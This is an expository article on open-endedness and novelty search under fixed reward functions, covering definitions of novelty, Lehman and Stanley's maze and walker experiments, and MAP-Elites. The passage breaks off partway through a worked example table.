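# Open-Endedness and Novelty Search under Fixed Reward Functions

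## What a fixed reward settles, and what counts as a new solution

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes the reward function in advance, as a rule that scores each behaviour or candidate solution. Evolutionary computation, in which a program breeds a population of candidates and keeps the better ones, uses the same kind of rule, called a fitness function. Engineers in other fields call it an objective. The reward is fixed if nobody revises it while the search runs.

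Open-endedness is a process's capacity to keep producing new things. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, have been trying to reproduce it since about 1990, and machine-learning researchers took up the problem later. Open-endedness is in tension with a fixed reward, which permanently settles what counts as good. It is not obvious how a search for the highest score could keep finding new things, or what would count as new.

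### What the designer settles in advance

Before a robot tries to leave a maze, its designer fixes a specification with four parts: a search space, an environment, a reward and a test for success. The search space is the set of all candidates that the system can represent. If a candidate is a list of twenty moves, each north, south, east or west, the space holds 4²⁰ lists, about 1.1 trillion, and doesn't include any route of twenty-one moves. The environment is the maze, with its walls, starting square and rule for collisions. The reward might be the negative of the straight-line distance between the robot's last square and the exit, so that closer is better. The test for success checks whether the robot is on the exit square.

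The reward and the test can differ, although in many systems they are the same (a program either passes its tests or doesn't). In the maze, a robot at the bottom of a dead end, with one wall between it and the exit, earns nearly the highest possible score but still fails the test.

With all four parts in place, every one of the 1.1 trillion lists of moves already has a score, because the environment turns a list into a final square and the reward turns that square into a number. The set of best lists is therefore fixed before the robot takes a step, even if nobody knows what is in it. The specification makes it possible to score any list, but the best lists still have to be found. In the same way, 8,051 has exactly two prime factors, 83 and 97, which most people would need a while to find but could check in a moment.

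A solution that follows strictly from the specification can still be very hard to find, and it can surprise the person who wrote the specification. A computer that tried a million lists of moves a second would need about thirteen days to try every list for the twenty-move maze, and some 38 billion years for a forty-move maze. Any practical search therefore looks at a tiny part of the space, and its strategy for choosing that part determines what it finds.

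An infinite search space may have no best candidate, only better and better ones. If the environment contains other learners, a candidate's score can change even though the reward rule stays the same.

### New to whom, and new in what way

The robot's first successful route is new to the robot, but whoever built the maze may already have known it. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (psychological) if it is new to the person or program that produced it, and H-creative (historical) if nobody has ever had it before. Her example is BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s that rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the measurements the original scientists had used. Almost all of BACON's results were only P-creative, but one, a more general version of a law of Joseph Black's, was also H-creative. The same procedure can produce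 either kind because H-creativity depends on what people already knew.

Boden also distinguishes three ways an idea can come about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity is a search for what the rules allow within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Most working scientists and artists do this nearly all the time. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. For example, chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have found the structure of benzene by trying more strings, so Friedrich von Kekulé had to allow the string to close into a ring.

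This is a third sense of "new", in which the search space itself has changed. If the robot's designer adds "climb" to the four moves, the robot can take routes over the walls that no list of the old moves could express. BACON never changed its search space in this way. Its programmers had primed it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden grants the critics' point that the greater achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature followed mathematical patterns at all.

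Boden thinks the line between exploring a space and transforming it is not clear-cut, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, made her scheme more exact by separating the rules that decide what belongs to the space, the rules by which a particular searcher moves through it, and the rules that assign value. A valuable idea can then belong to the space but be out of reach of the searcher's method. For example, a robot that only alters its last three moves will miss most of the maze. Changing the method makes new results available without changing the space, and Wiggins observes that an outsider often could not tell whether the method or the space had changed.

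He also shows that transformation can be redescribed as exploration one level up, where the search is through possible sets of rules. Boden answers that exploration leaves all the starting rules unchanged, while transformation changes some of them, even if the rules for changing rules stay fixed. I think both are right, at least about the mathematics. Under a fixed specification, then, a program that can rewrite its own list of moves transforms the space of routes while exploring a larger space of programs, which the designer did fix.

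A growing number of different results is poor evidence that the space of possible results has changed. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor discusses a model by Arend Hintze in which agents walk over a grid. Each agent's genome is a string built from three instructions (left, right, forward), and an agent earns more for crossing squares that few others cross. The genomes grew exponentially more complex, as measured by how far a compression program could shrink them. Taylor replies that no genome in this world can ever do anything except turn and step, so the model explores its space but cannot open up a larger one. More generally, he adds, a fitness function that the programmer wrote outside the evolving system cannot itself evolve. In Hintze's model, the payoffs change as other agents move, but the rule that computes them stays fixed.

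Physical systems complicate this because the designer's description of the search space may be incomplete. Boden recounts an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve electronic oscillators in hardware and ended up with a crude radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Artificial evolution had originated a new sensor, although critics had argued that it could only improve existing ones. It did so through properties of the circuit board that the experimenters had not considered part of the problem.

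### A definition built on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, measure novelty by how badly an observer predicts what is coming. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer O has seen the artifacts up to time t and uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if it meets two conditions.

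- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that, if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, there is always a less predictable artifact further in the future. Learnability requires that the observer predict any given future artifact better after watching for longer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper they read makes the next less baffling.

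In an example that can be calculated exactly, a robot wanders along an endless corridor, taking one step left or right at random each minute. The artifact is the robot's position. After watching t steps, an observer's best guess for any later step is the robot's current position, and the expected squared error of that guess for step T is T − t. After ten steps, the error is 10 for step 20 and 40 for step 50, and it keeps growing with distance, so novelty holds. If the observer waits until step 15, the error for step 20 drops from 10 to 5, so learnability holds too.

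If the system prints random digits from 0 to 9, an observer who has worked out that all ten are equally likely does best by guessing 4.5, and the expected squared error is 8.25 for every digit. Novelty requires the expected error to be larger for some later artifact, so the digits are not novel, even though each one is unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues use television static as an example of this. They add that a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails in the opposite way, because it stays surprising but nothing learned from the old channels helps with the next one.

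The corridor also exposes a weakness in the two conditions, because a robot moving at random meets both and few people would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues leave interest to the observer's choice of loss, which the observer must make without knowledge of the system, so someone who cares about more than position can reach a different verdict. That is a reasonable reply, but it moves much of the difficulty into choosing the loss. A second weakness appears if the corridor has walls at both ends, because the prediction error then rises towards a ceiling in smaller and smaller steps. The inequalities require the error to rise but set no minimum increase, so they can still hold long after any human observer has stopped noticing a difference.

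### Whose verdict, and over how long

Because the definition depends on prediction, two observers can disagree about the same system and both be right. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student finds them surprising and instructive, and an alien who knows far more about aerospace understands them all and finds none of them new. The machine is open-ended only for the student. An oracle that knew perfect play at Go would see nothing novel in AlphaZero, the self-taught successor to the champion program AlphaGo, while an average club player would eventually be unable to learn more from it. Once we specify the observer, whether a group of people or a model, we can judge the system by measuring how well that observer predicts what comes next.

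Whether a system counts as open-ended depends just as much on how long it is observed. Every real observer watches for a limited period, which Hughes and colleagues write as τ, and a system may be open-ended only up to τ. They put τ at roughly one month for AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, after which novelty began to level off. The limit can also be the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will find it novel and learnable for years, until their memory fills up and they have forgotten the definition of a derivative by the time they reach the chain rule. From then on, a longer reading history no longer helps, and Wikipedia stops being learnable for them. On a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, they would run out of articles before they ran out of memory.

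Neither condition requires the system to explore its whole search space, so a process can satisfy an observer for decades and still leave entire regions unexplored.

### Conditions for open-ended evolution, and a weaker definition

A decade earlier Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had come at the subject from the builder's side. They proposed four conditions that an evolving world must meet, without claiming that the four are enough:

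1. Individuals must satisfy some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of satisfying it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may cap their size and complexity.

The criterion keeps the population from becoming trivial. The second condition is needed because no human designer could write an endless series of tasks, whereas evolution creates its own, as when trees made giraffes possible. The third is needed for a similar reason, since an outside authority that assigned individuals to opportunities would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet. Soros and Stanley deliberately leave fitness off the list. They argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further discoveries, so ranking individuals by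 merit risks closing off important paths.

They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature may reproduce only if it travels to a spot whose colours roughly match its own and settles there, after which its body becomes ground on which others can settle. In the control runs, the creatures could not sense one another, so the only usable colours were those present at the start. Over 50,000 reproductions, the spread of the creatures' paths (the average variance in position) was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the controls in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in another, with five runs of each kind per world. The result is suggestive but somewhat built in, because hiding the creatures from each other removes most of the places to settle. Nor can any finite run establish that variety would have kept growing. Still, a fixed pass-or-fail matching rule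 supported a widening range of behaviour, because each creature that settled changed the environment in which the next had to meet the rule.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues drops the requirement that the system be an evolving population, and they regard learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. Its closest predecessor is in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023). Under that earlier definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it will at some later time produce something new to that observer. Each new product adds at least one to the number of distinct products, so that number eventually exceeds any finite limit. A search through twenty-move routes therefore cannot be open-ended for an observer who counts routes, whatever its reward, because there are only 1.1 trillion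 such routes.

Many dull processes also qualify as open-ended, however. Sigaud and colleagues point out that a naive observer would accept a system that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, or one that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its physical maximum. They suggest either demanding more of the observer or requiring the process to generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals of one kind. The prediction test rules out counting more directly, because an observer who has learned the rule predicts each goal without error, so the goals are no longer novel.

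All of these accounts are hard to test, because a strict test would have to run forever. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting how many novel goals an agent has discovered and extrapolating the curve. They treat a curve that keeps rising, even logarithmically, as evidence that the agent is open-ended, and one that flattens to a constant as evidence against it. They concede that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) surveyed artificial life and computational creativity and found no agreed standard measure in either field.

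The maze robot raises few of these worries because its task ends when it gets out, and the distance to the exit captures nearly everything its designer wanted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the whole field implicitly assumes that learning means finding a solution and that reward maximisation is a good way to think about every goal. Without these assumptions, three questions about search under a fixed reward remain open. Can it find solutions nobody foresaw, given that the best ones are settled from the start? Can it keep producing novelty without end, or does it stop when the environment or the search space is exhausted? Can it find value that the reward does not measure?

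## Novelty search: rewarding difference instead of progress

Suppose the maze robot has reached the wall at the end of its dead end, 2 metres from the exit in a straight line, and the only open route leads back to a junction 9 metres away. An evolutionary search breeds slightly altered copies of its best scorers. A copy that backs out of the dead end scores worse than its parent, so the search discards it. After enough generations, nearly the whole population ends up at that wall.

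In a maze, novelty search rewards a robot for ending up where earlier robots have not, regardless of its distance from the exit. Lehman and Stanley first described the method in 2008 and set it out in full in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), which tested it on mazes and on a walking robot.

### Deception and stepping stones

The maze reward is deceptive because improving the score leads search towards dead ends and away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like the opposite of escaping. Pushing is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that can lead search to a better one even if it scores poorly itself. In the maze, the stepping stones are robots that get partway along the real route, but the reward ranks them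 below the robots at the wall because they are farther from the goal in a straight line.

For practical purposes, Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This includes problems whose reward gives no direction, such as a combination lock that either opens or stays shut. The maze is also deceptive in the narrower sense that its reward points the wrong way.

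Whether a reward is deceptive depends partly on how a method uses it. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, discuss a theorem that rules out dead ends for one class of tasks. These tasks have finitely many situations, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and later rewards count for steadily less. In such a task, any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that falls short of the best can be improved by changing what it does in a single situation. To find that change, a learner needs to know how much reward each action eventually leads to in each situation. For a maze of 100 squares and four moves, that is 400 numbers, so a learner could estimate them all given enough time and avoid dead ends. But a robot with continuous sensors has infinitely many situations, and a search that receives one score for a whole run gets no information about which moves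 earned it.

Designers can work around deception by breaking a task into graded stages, but they have to know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley argue that identifying them gets harder as goals become more ambitious. Designers can also protect unusual candidates, for instance by making similar ones share their score. More varied robots then survive, but the same misleading distance still influences which ones reproduce.

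### The algorithm, step by step

Novelty search needs only a small change to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Run every candidate and record its behaviour descriptor, the numbers that the designer has chosen to summarise what a candidate does. For the maze robot, these could be the two coordinates of its final position.
2. Measure the distance from that descriptor to the descriptors of the rest of the population and of the archive, which is a stored collection of earlier behaviours.
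3. Average the distances to the k nearest of these. The average is the candidate's novelty score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Choose the highest-scoring candidates as parents, and make altered copies of them for the next generation.
6. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.

The goal appears only in the last step, as a test for when to stop. In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

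ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, k is 2, and earlier candidates finished at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A new candidate at 2.5 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour and 1.5 from the next, so it scores the average, 1.0. A new candidate at 7 is 5 and 6 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 5.5. If the threshold is 2, only the candidate at 7 enters the archive.

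Suppose another candidate arrives at 7.2 after the one at 2.5 has dropped out of the population. It would have scored 5.7 before anything was stored at 7, but now it scores 2.7 because one of its neighbours is only 0.2 away. That score is still high enough to enter the archive. The next candidate, at 7.1, has two close neighbours and scores 0.1, so the region around 7 is no longer worth visiting.

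In their experiments, Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used squared distances, which favour remote behaviours more strongly. Raisbeck and colleagues point out that a squared distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense, because going through an intermediate point can shorten the total distance. On the number line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2.

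Novelty search breeds from the candidates that have ended up in sparse areas, then tests where their offspring end up. It cannot target an empty region directly, because nobody knows which change to a robot's controller would lead there. The search differs from a random walk because the archive lowers the reward for reaching familiar regions.

Novelty search measures novelty in the space of behaviours, which usually has few dimensions by design, although the space of genomes is usually large. Millions of different controllers may all leave a robot in the same corner, and these count as one behaviour. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, use this difference between the two spaces to answer the common objection that the method will get lost in a vast search space.

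Lehman and Stanley also argue that if an evolutionary method begins with simple controllers and gradually adds parts, novelty search will tend to exhaust the simple behaviours before moving on to more complex ones. Once a two-legged robot has fallen over in every easy way, it has to stay upright for a moment to do anything new, and later it has to take a step. They took the idea partly from a contested view in biology that complexity grows mainly because organisms drift away from a minimum complexity, with little help from selection.

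### Two mazes and a walking robot

The candidates in Lehman and Stanley's experiments were artificial neural networks that controlled simulated robots. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolved them, starting with small networks and adding nodes and connections over time. Lehman and Stanley used the same NEAT settings for both rewards in each experiment.

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated roughly where the goal lay. Its network converted the readings into turning and forward motion. Under the fitness reward, a robot's score was a constant minus its distance from the goal at the end of a run. Under novelty search, the descriptor was the robot's final position. The population held 250 robots, and each search could test up to 250,000 robots in total. A robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the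 goal. In a control condition, the robots received random scores.

| Reward | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for fitness-based search. Runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 20,447 and 48,705, but the difference was statistically significant across 40 runs. On the hard maze, where a robot must pass through areas much further from the goal, rewarding fitness worked no better than assigning random scores. Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average in the runs where it solved that maze. Plots of the robots' final positions support the explanation, since robots bred for fitness clustered in the dead ends while those bred for novelty spread over the whole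 maze.

The four goal sensors affect how the results should be interpreted. Novelty search removed the goal from selection, but every robot could still sense where the goal was, and its network could use that information to reach new places.

The second experiment tested whether the method worked beyond mazes. A simulated two-legged robot with six joint movements had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Its network's only inputs were a ground-contact signal from each foot. Most early controllers fell over. A fitness function rewards the one that falls furthest, which is seldom a step towards walking. Novelty search used the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, as its descriptor.

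Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, while the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8 metres. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80 per cent of its runs, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. This comparison isolates the effect of rewarding novelty less well than the maze comparison, because the descriptor contained the robot's position at every second and the fitness function used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley answer that nobody could add the timing to the fitness function without favouring a particular style of walking. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra information.

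The networks evolved for novelty were also smaller than those evolved for fitness, with about 25 connections compared with 67 on the medium maze, and 88 compared with 273 for the walker. Some of the difference in the maze may reflect the longer fitness runs, since NEAT keeps adding connections. Other researchers soon repeated the main result with different methods. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze findings in 2009 with an algorithm that lacked NEAT's protection for unusual networks. In his tests, novelty alone reached the goal fastest, and novelty combined with fitness reached it more precisely.

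Mouret's result fits a weakness that Lehman and Stanley acknowledge. Novelty search does not reward refining a solution it has already found. They suggest passing its best results to an ordinary optimiser, and they warn against concluding that novelty is the better reward in general. Their experiments show that a fixed reward can be the obstacle, because the same search algorithm succeeds without it in the same environment and with the same networks.

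### How much the walls and the descriptor contribute

Novelty search did not need the exit's location, but it relied on other choices by the designer, such as enclosing the maze. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into the empty area outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

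The line from the worked example shows why. Suppose candidates have already finished at every whole number from 0 to 10. With k still at 2, a newcomer at 4.5 scores 0.5 and one at 12 scores 2.5. If the line ends at 10, search has to fill the gaps, but if the line is endless, search can always gain more novelty by going further out. Closed walls had likewise been guiding the search in the maze. A robot outside them can gain novelty by wandering off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about corridors.

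Lehman and Stanley suggest that a designer could restore the guidance by discarding candidates that fail a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze. This resembles the criterion for reproduction that Soros and Stanley later proposed for evolving worlds. Discarding candidates this way also makes selection depend again on a judgement about acceptable behaviour, although a much weaker one than a ranking by distance.

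Novelty search still solved the closed hard maze about as quickly when Lehman and Stanley lengthened the descriptor to 400 numbers by recording the robot's position 200 times during a run. They attribute this to NEAT trying simpler networks first, since erratic routes generally require more complicated networks and so appear later than simple routes.

Cruder descriptors also worked. Lehman and Stanley laid 24 grids over the maze, from 2 by 2 squares to about 17 million by 17 million, and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Even the slowest grid, 4 by 4, took only 117,107 evaluations on average, though it distinguished just sixteen finishing areas.

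Novelty search did much worse with a descriptor made from the fitness score, which rewarded robots for finishing at an unusual distance from the goal. It solved 11 of 40 runs. (Lehman and Stanley give fitness-based search 4 successes here, although their main results say 3.) This descriptor treats a robot in the dead end and a robot on the real route as the same if both are the same distance from the goal. Once search has filled the dead end, a stepping stone at that distance no longer counts as new. The coarse grids merge only neighbouring positions, so they still distinguish robots in distant parts of the maze.

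Which behaviours a descriptor merges therefore matters more than how many numbers it contains. Novelty search can also treat random noise as new behaviour, which *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes as the "noisy TV" problem. If a screen in the maze displayed random digits, and the descriptor included the last twenty digits a robot had seen, the robot could earn novelty for ever by standing in front of the screen. The definition by Hughes and colleagues rules out such noise with a test of prediction, but novelty search measures only distance to earlier behaviours.

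Results on larger problems are less favourable to selecting for novelty alone. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that this does no better than selecting for fitness when a task has a large range of states and actions, so researchers tend to combine the two. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examined evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the new candidates. The average novelty of the candidates did not predict how well a search performed, but frequent improvements did. The study did not test novelty search, because this novelty arose during ordinary optimisation, but it is evidence against treating many unfamiliar candidates as a sign of useful exploration.

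### What the search tends towards in the long run

Most random controllers leave a robot near its starting point, so sampling controllers at random gives a very uneven sample of behaviours. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search acts like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because behaviours can't be sampled directly. A designer can choose a network's connections at random, but must run the network to find out where the robot ends up in the maze.

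If the goal region covered one five-hundredth of the maze floor, a search that sampled final positions evenly would hit it after about 500 trials on average. Such a search does not aim for the goal, so its only advantage over fitness-based search is that it does not get trapped. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) reports that, as expected, the archive spread almost evenly across the floor of a deceptive maze over 20 runs, and the search eventually reached all 36 squares of a 6 by 6 grid.

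However, uniform sampling can't explain the success of the 400-number descriptor. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be about 10¹²⁰ combinations. A robot can't jump from place to place, so it could produce only a small fraction of them, but even that fraction would be far too large to sample evenly in tens of thousands of evaluations. Lehman and Stanley's account, in which simple behaviours come first, fits this result better.

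It is also doubtful that the search keeps spreading indefinitely. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, disputes the common description of novelty search as divergent and without an objective. He argues that the search is for an archive that is good as a whole. A good archive covers the space, so that every point lies within some distance ε of a stored one, without storing points too close together. Mathematicians call such a set an ε-net. On a line from 0 to 10, the whole numbers form an ε-net for ε = 0.9, since no point is more than 0.5 from a whole number and no two whole numbers are closer than 1.

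In a bounded space with a fixed threshold, the archive must eventually stop growing. If a new candidate had to finish more than 0.9 from everything stored, nothing could join those eleven points. Wiegand makes the more surprising claim that the archive can also stop making progress in an unbounded space. His candidates were lists of five numbers, to which the program made small random changes, with k set to 3. He measured distance between the lists, without a separate behaviour space. He tried seven combinations of parents and offspring, with 50 runs of 500 generations for each. In all of them, the archive continued to grow but coverage stopped improving, because the search was adding points inside the region it had already reached.

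Wiegand attributes this to the shrinking share of the archive that lies at its outer edge, where offspring are most likely to land somewhere new. A small breeding population may also represent that edge poorly, and a version that bred from the whole archive took longer to converge. However, he estimated packing as half the largest distance between any two stored points, while his own definition uses the smallest, so the point where packing overtakes coverage has no clear meaning. The levelling of coverage is better evidence, but a run of 500 generations cannot show whether coverage would stay level indefinitely.

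In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) accept these two aims of novelty search and look for better ways to balance them. One way is to breed from recent additions to the archive, which mostly lie near its edge. In a two-dimensional test, this added points faster, but it left gaps in the middle when they used only the most recent tenth or fifth. They also found that random growth fills space poorly in higher dimensions. When they centred a small ball on each stored point, the balls filled about 43 per cent of a test region in two dimensions but only 0.5 per cent in six, where the densest known arrangement fills 37 per cent.

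Lehman and Stanley note that a maze contains infinitely many positions, so a search could keep producing robots that finish at very slightly different points, perhaps with ever more complex networks. They concede that a person would find the results underwhelming.

### Distance, and what the archive is for

The uniform-sampling account describes only the long run, and a search may be uneven for a long time before then. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied this with behaviours that lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring arms can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Straight-line distance therefore makes the inner part of the spiral look more crowded than it is, so the search drifts outwards. Random changes to the genome can add to this drift. If the genome is an angle, the same change moves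 a candidate further along an outer arm than an inner one.

Salehi and colleagues compared straight-line distance with distance along the curve, and the angle genome with one that moved candidates evenly. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times without an archive. Only distance along the curve with even movement covered the whole spiral. But with an unlimited archive, the search covered it even under the worst combination. The population first moved outwards and filled the outer arms with stored behaviours. This left more novelty in the inner arms, so the population returned to them. These swings became smaller over time.

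On the spiral, the archive worked because it sent the population back to areas it had already explored, whereas the usual explanation, given by Lehman and Stanley among others, is that the archive discourages search from returning to such areas. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to send the population back and failed to cover the spiral. Consistent success required more than 1,000 entries.

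Salehi and colleagues had found a related fault a year earlier, in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot and a descriptor of 32 numbers. With archives limited to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries, behaviours lost their novelty after the search had visited them but later regained some of it. A search can then keep rediscovering behaviours it has dropped from its archive. Each setting had only three runs, and every version still completed the task within about a hundred generations. In the closed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley had limited the archive to 250 entries and still solved the maze in all 40 runs, so the archive size a search needs depends heavily on the behaviour space.

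### Who chooses the differences that count

Raisbeck and colleagues object that novelty search depends on the beliefs of whoever writes the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that "like the fitness function, this measure must be fitted to the domain." The final position works as a descriptor in a maze because the designer already knows that the task is to reach a place. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* also treats prior knowledge as necessary for choosing the descriptor. If a designer tries several descriptors and reports the best, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the algorithm.

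A more general descriptor would reduce this dependence. Raisbeck and colleagues describe researchers who use every state the system observes, or the entire memory of a simulated computer. Another option is to list the actions a controller would take in a chosen set of situations. If the set is broad enough, this list contains everything that any other descriptor could extract from the controller's behaviour. But somebody still has to choose the situations and decide how to weight them. Two controllers may also differ only in situations that neither ever meets, so the difference has no effect on what they do.

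Researchers can also let a program learn the descriptor. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) proposes this because designing a space by hand requires knowledge of both the system and the task. A neural network can, for example, compress camera images from each run into a few numbers, which the search then uses to measure the distance between runs. The designer no longer has to name the important features for each task, but still chooses the camera, the network and what the network must preserve. Compression may also discard a small detail that turns out to be a stepping stone.

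*BR-NS* keeps the descriptor, which reflects the designer's view of which features matter, but replaces the archive with two neural networks. One has random, fixed connections, and the other learns to reproduce its output for behaviours the search has visited. A large mismatch between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar behaviour, so the mismatch serves as the novelty score. This avoids comparing each behaviour with thousands of stored points. On the four-legged robot, Salehi and colleagues found that old behaviours regained novelty less often than with an archive.

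### Whether novelty is itself a fixed reward

Novelty search replaces one rule with another, and the designer writes the new rule before the search begins. In the simplest version, the descriptor, the distance, k and the threshold stay fixed. A learned descriptor may change, but the designer chooses the learning procedure in advance. Novelty might therefore seem to be another fixed reward.

The distance reward gives every list of moves a score from the start, but novelty search can't score one until it has earlier candidates to compare it with. When earlier candidates had finished at 0, 1 and 2, a newcomer at 7 scored 5.5. If the search stores it, the next candidate to finish at exactly 7 scores 2.5. If that one is stored too, a third scores 0, although all three did the same thing and were scored by the same rule. Doncieux and colleagues (2019) point out that the same individual has different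 fitness values in different generations, so the landscape of high and low scores keeps changing.

The rule is a function N(b, H) of the new behaviour b and the history H, which consists of the archive and the current population. The function never changes, so if H counts as part of the state of the world, novelty is a fixed reward over a larger state. If the state includes only the robot and the maze, novelty is not a fixed reward, because the reward for a given behaviour changes during the search. The payoffs in Hintze's grid world can be described in the same two ways.

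The first description is better for asking what the designer decided in advance, because it includes everything that produces the scores. It also makes sense of Wiegand's argument. A fixed standard can measure how well spread out a whole archive is, even though no single behaviour has a permanent rank. Lehman and Stanley replaced the maze's objective with one that applies to the whole archive.

The second description better explains how the search escapes a dead end. The first robot to reach the wall gets a high novelty score, but as others join it, scores there fall and robots elsewhere become more likely to be chosen as parents. The population can get stuck in one place permanently only if the archive is too small to keep a record of where the search has been. This holds only when the score measures novelty alone. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes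 this pure novelty search from methods that add the objective back into the score. Those methods can again draw the population to the dead end.

Adding to the history does not help novelty search distinguish behaviors that the descriptor treats as identical. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, two robots that reach the same square by different routes receive the same novelty score, whatever the history contains.

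## Adding diversity and curiosity to a fixed reward

Novelty search gets the maze robot out of its dead end by ignoring the distance to the exit, but it doesn't favor quick routes over slow ones. Two families of methods keep the designer's reward and change how the search explores. Quality-diversity methods look for many different kinds of solutions and the best one of each kind. Exploration bonuses add to the task reward when a learner visits unfamiliar situations.

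### MAP-Elites, line by line

The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in full. The designer supplies a reward and a behaviour descriptor, then divides the descriptor's range into cells. If the candidates are robot bodies and the descriptor is height and weight, one cell might hold tall, light robots. Each cell stores only the best candidate found for it so far, called its elite. The algorithm runs as follows:

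1. Start with an empty grid.
2. Generate some random candidates, measure each one's descriptor and reward, and put it in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick one of the filled cells at random, with equal chances for all.
4. Make a randomly altered copy of its elite.
5. Measure the copy's descriptor and reward.
6. If the copy's cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy has a higher reward.
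7. Go back to step 3 until time runs out, then return the whole grid.

The reward matters only when two candidates compete for the same cell. Step 3 doesn't use it, so a low-reward elite gets as many offspring as the best one.

Suppose a river has three landings on its north bank (A, B and C) and four on its south bank (p, q, r and s), with a bridge from every northern landing to every southern one. That makes twelve bridges. A guard posted at a landing watches every bridge that ends there, and the town can afford three guards. The best plan is to post them at A, B and C, where they watch all twelve. Let the descriptor be the number of guards, so that the grid has one cell for each number. A run might go like this:

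| Parent | New plan | Bridges watched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | p, q, r | 9 | Fills the three-guard cell |
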